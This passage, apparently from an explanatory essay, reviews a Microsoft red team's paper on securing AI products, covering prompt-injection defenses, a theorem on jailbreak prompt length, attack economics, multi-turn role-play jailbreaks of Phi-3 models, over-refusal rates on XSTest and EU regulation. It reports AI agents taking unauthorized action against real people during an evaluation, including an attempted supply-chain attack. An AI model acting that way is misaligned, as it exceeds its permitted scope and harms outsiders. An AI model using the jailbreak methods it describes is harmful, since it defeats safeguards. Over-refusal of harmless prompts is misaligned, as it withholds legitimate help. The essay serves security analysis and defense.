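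David C largely accepts this reply. He advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the model and points them to the CaMeL paper. He also recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person, a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use. He suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a product, the product may be a poor use of a language model.

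David C therefore disagrees with the red team mostly about what to expect from the history of software security. Bullwinkel and colleagues look at how the problem of buffer overflows turned out, while David C looks at the breaches that came before better defenses against SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

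The buffer-overflow comparison is weakest on how much the defense restricts legitimate use. Few programs need to run their input as code, so forbidding it affects almost nobody, but people often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by setting up any meeting a colleague requests by email. Costa and colleagues found that in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depended on data that the agent had to look up. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes the developers of another protective system, who concluded that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit."

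The forecast is therefore believable for products with narrow jobs. An email summarizer doesn't need remote images, clickable links or a tool for sending mail, so its developers can remove all three now. An assistant that answers mail, books meetings and pays bills has to let other people's messages influence its actions. Its safety will depend partly on the model's resistance to injection, which is improving quickly but is not guaranteed. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called prompt injection "far from a solved problem," and according to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that it may never be fully solved.

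## Why the paper expects no final fix: attack costs, repeated repair and regulation

In Lesson 8, Bullwinkel and colleagues extend this doubt from prompt injection to AI safety and security in general. They object to what they see as a habit in the AI safety community of treating such weaknesses as purely technical problems. They welcome scientific breakthroughs but think it unrealistic to expect these alone to guarantee safety. As an example of the opposing view, they cite the founding letter of Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024.

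The founders of Safe Superintelligence describe safety and capabilities as "technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" and plan on "making sure our safety always remains ahead." But they don't guarantee safety or say that technology is enough. Just after the passage the red team quotes, they add an economic safeguard, a business model that they say will protect safety and security from short-term commercial pressure. They are also writing about an AI far beyond today's, while the red team tests products that people are already trying to break.

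Sutskever has since moved closer to the red team's position. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now considers it more important to release AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine what they haven't seen. He expected governments and the public to want to act, and rival companies to cooperate on safety. Microsoft can sound as hopeful as the letter, and when it announced the red team's paper it looked forward to AI systems that are "inherently safe and secure."

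### A theorem about long prompts

The red team's case against a guarantee rests partly on mathematics. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well in some respect and one that behaves badly. They give every sentence a score for that behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Safety training makes the bad component's share of the mixture smaller, but a prompt can make it larger again. They prove that some prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component:

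(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. α is the bad component's share before any prompt. β measures how different the two components are, as a lower bound on the average divergence between them per sentence. A high β means that a single sentence can shift the balance a long way. ε sets how close the model has to come to the bad component. If that component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, the prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

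Wolf and colleagues estimated the first two quantities for models in Meta's Llama family, putting log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Within those ranges, an attack is hardest when log 1/α is 30, which makes the bad component's share about one in ten trillion, and β is 5. With those values and ε at 0.1, the formula gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about seven sentences. Making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences if β stayed the same.

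Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times higher in a safety-trained Llama 2 model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out, which would undo some of the protection.

The result assumes that the model divides into two such components, that they remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that nothing outside the model can block a prompt or an answer. Wolf and colleagues do cover one weak kind of filter, which generates several answers and returns the best-behaved one. With β at 5, choosing from 100 answers lengthens the required prompt by about 0.9 sentences. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can reject every answer and return nothing.

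Bullwinkel and colleagues leave these conditions out. In their paraphrase, a long enough prompt can elicit "any output" that a model has a nonzero chance of producing. Wolf and colleagues prove a narrower result about a type of behavior and the average score of the next sentence. A model that can be pushed into one hostile sentence won't necessarily write ten correct pages of dangerous instructions.

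Still, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone. It also fits Wolf and colleagues' experiments, in which a safety-trained Llama 2 model began to misbehave after about three sentences. But the theorem proves only that a bad prompt exists, and a developer can't use it to estimate how much work an attacker must do to find one in a finished product.

### What an attack costs

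Security engineers have long worked without guarantees. Their usual aim, which Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt for AI, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain from it. An attack pays when

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attack + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of incurring it. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal spends $800 finding an attack that works on one victim in ten and brings in $5,000 when it works. Each attempt costs $1 to run and carries a 1% risk of a $5,000 fine.

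| | One victim | 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $500 | $500,000 |
| Finding the attack | $800 | $800 |
| Running it | $1 | $1,000 |
| Expected penalty | $50 | $50,000 |
| Result | Loss of $351 | Profit of $448,200 |

The criminal has to find the attack only once, so it loses money against one victim but is profitable from the second onward. If defenders raised the cost of finding it 40-fold, from $800 to $32,000, it would still be profitable from the 72nd victim. Combining the higher cost with fast repair would work better. If defenders fixed the flaw after 50 attempts, the $32,000 attack would lose money, while the $800 one would already have earned more than $21,000.

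Jailbreaks are especially easy to reuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten ones circulate widely on online forums, so most people who use a jailbreak need almost no effort to find it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the cost of jailbreaking most models was low, but some models have since become harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer one. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

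The comparison covers only requests related to biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute reports that attacks take increasing effort for certain models and certain kinds of request, but it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Several hours of an expert's time is also not much for a method that others can copy. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may become a poor measure of how hard systems are to attack.

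AI is probably also making ordinary software flaws easier to find. In its 2025 report, the institute estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 it reported a doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. In July the institute found that recent open-weight models, which attackers can run without a provider watching, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

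These measurements cover ability, not what criminals pay. Defenders can use the same models, as the institute's engineers did when they searched their own research platform for configuration mistakes. But a company benefits only if it repairs what it finds. An attacker needs only one product with an old video library or an unpatched copy of vLLM, and cheap automated searches make it worthwhile to check products that were once too obscure.

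The economic argument applies best to criminals who want money. A foreign intelligence service may value one official's mail at far more than any market price and have little fear of prosecution. Someone who wants revenge or attention may accept a financial loss. For someone who wants to cause damage, the value in the formula is the victim's loss, which in a hospital could be very large. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that well-resourced adversaries will always be able to break in, but they don't say what a product should do about attackers who aren't deterred by cost. Measures that limit what a hijacked assistant can reach are more useful against such attackers, because they reduce the damage however much the attacker is willing to spend.

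### Breaking and fixing Phi-3

The red team's main method for raising the cost of attacks is the break-fix cycle, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. In each round, developers first assembled safety data by adapting public datasets and writing new examples in response to the red team's findings. They then trained the model on this data mixed with ordinary examples of good answers, and ran safety and quality tests to choose a candidate for release. The red team attacked the candidate, and the developers used its findings and the test results to identify what to work on in the next round.

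The testers imitated two kinds of user, neither of them a determined expert with weeks to spend. The less skilled user asked directly for harmful content, either in a single prompt or over a conversation of five or eight turns automated with GPT-4. The more skilled user disguised requests with simple codes, used public jailbreaks or led the model toward the harmful request step by step.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that after several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's own prompts. This shows that the training worked on the problems the team had been looking for, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the same team's findings had shaped the training data. It also doesn't show how much repetition helped, because the figure compares the models before and after the whole process, and a single large round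 might have achieved much of the improvement. Finally, the figure is based on harmful answers, whereas the economic argument is about how long an attacker would need to get one.

Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model announced in August 2024, still had weaknesses when Microsoft's testers attacked it in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. The team already knew that gradual, multi-turn attacks could work and had used them on the original Phi-3 models.

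Repair can also make a product less useful. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%, respectively. Some of this tradeoff is avoidable, since Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. A developer who counted only successful attacks would choose Phi-3-small, even though it refused the most harmless prompts of the three.

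Bullwinkel and colleagues recognize that a repair can introduce new risks. They therefore suggest "purple teaming," in which attackers and defenders work continually instead of stopping after one round. Microsoft now wants to bring outsiders into this work. Its External Red Team Alliance funds universities and is building a network of specialists who can join operations that need knowledge of a particular language, region or type of attack. Kumar calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases, but his announcement of the alliance doesn't report any flaws that the network has found or Microsoft has repaired.

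### Failures that nobody can repair

A break-fix cycle depends on somebody noticing a failure and still being able to fix it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will not hold for superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from their failures, they write, but the first serious failure of an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems would help only if their lessons carried over to the dangerous one, and there would be no second attempt if they did not.

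If they are right, lesson 8 is not a workable plan for the kind of AI that Safe Superintelligence wants to build. Their argument applies much less to the products in the red team's paper, because developers had time to patch the old copy of FFmpeg and, in most cases, the token-length leak.

Some product failures resemble, on a smaller scale, the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. An eavesdropper who records encrypted chatbot traffic leaves no trace on the service, so the company may never learn that it has something to fix. A patient can't make a leaked medical record private again. Microsoft can publish a safer version of Phi-3, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. In such cases a company has to find the flaw before release, because continued testing afterward does little to help.

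Testing can itself endanger outsiders. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The cycle worked, in that the institute noticed the failure, investigated it and tightened the security of its test environment. But the "break" stage had put people at risk who had not agreed to take part.

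### Duties for developers and penalties for attackers

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect regulation to raise the cost of attacks in two ways. Governments can require companies to follow strict security practices, which makes attacks harder. They can also punish attackers, which raises the expected penalty.

Punishment is the less promising of the two against cheap, anonymous attacks. In the invented example, fines would have to be about ten times higher before the criminal stopped making money on each additional victim. Even fines that high have no effect if the attacker lives in a country that won't prosecute. Broad hacking laws may also deter independent researchers who would have reported a flaw.

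Security duties apply to companies that a government can identify and fine. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including products that contain AI. Manufacturers will have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of each product's software components, test security regularly and provide updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

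Most of these duties don't apply until December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. It is too early to tell whether the law has made products harder to attack, because reporting began less than three months ago and the main duties are still a year away.

The Act fits the old weaknesses in lesson 7 better than the new ones. A manufacturer that ships a product with an outdated video library would break a clear rule, and the component list would help it find the mistake. Because no update removes prompt injection, regulators will have to decide how much protection against it is enough. Even for older flaws, the law largely excludes services that run entirely on a website. It also places few or no duties on volunteers who give away open-source software,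 although a company that builds their code into a commercial product must check it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that even if developers could guarantee that an AI system obeyed an agreed set of rules, the work wouldn't end, because people would change the rules as their priorities shifted. For example, the outdated copy of FFmpeg that the red team found was poor engineering at the time, but from December 2027, selling a product with the same flaw in the EU could be illegal. The argument about changing rules doesn't depend on any theorem about language models or on the cost of a jailbreak.
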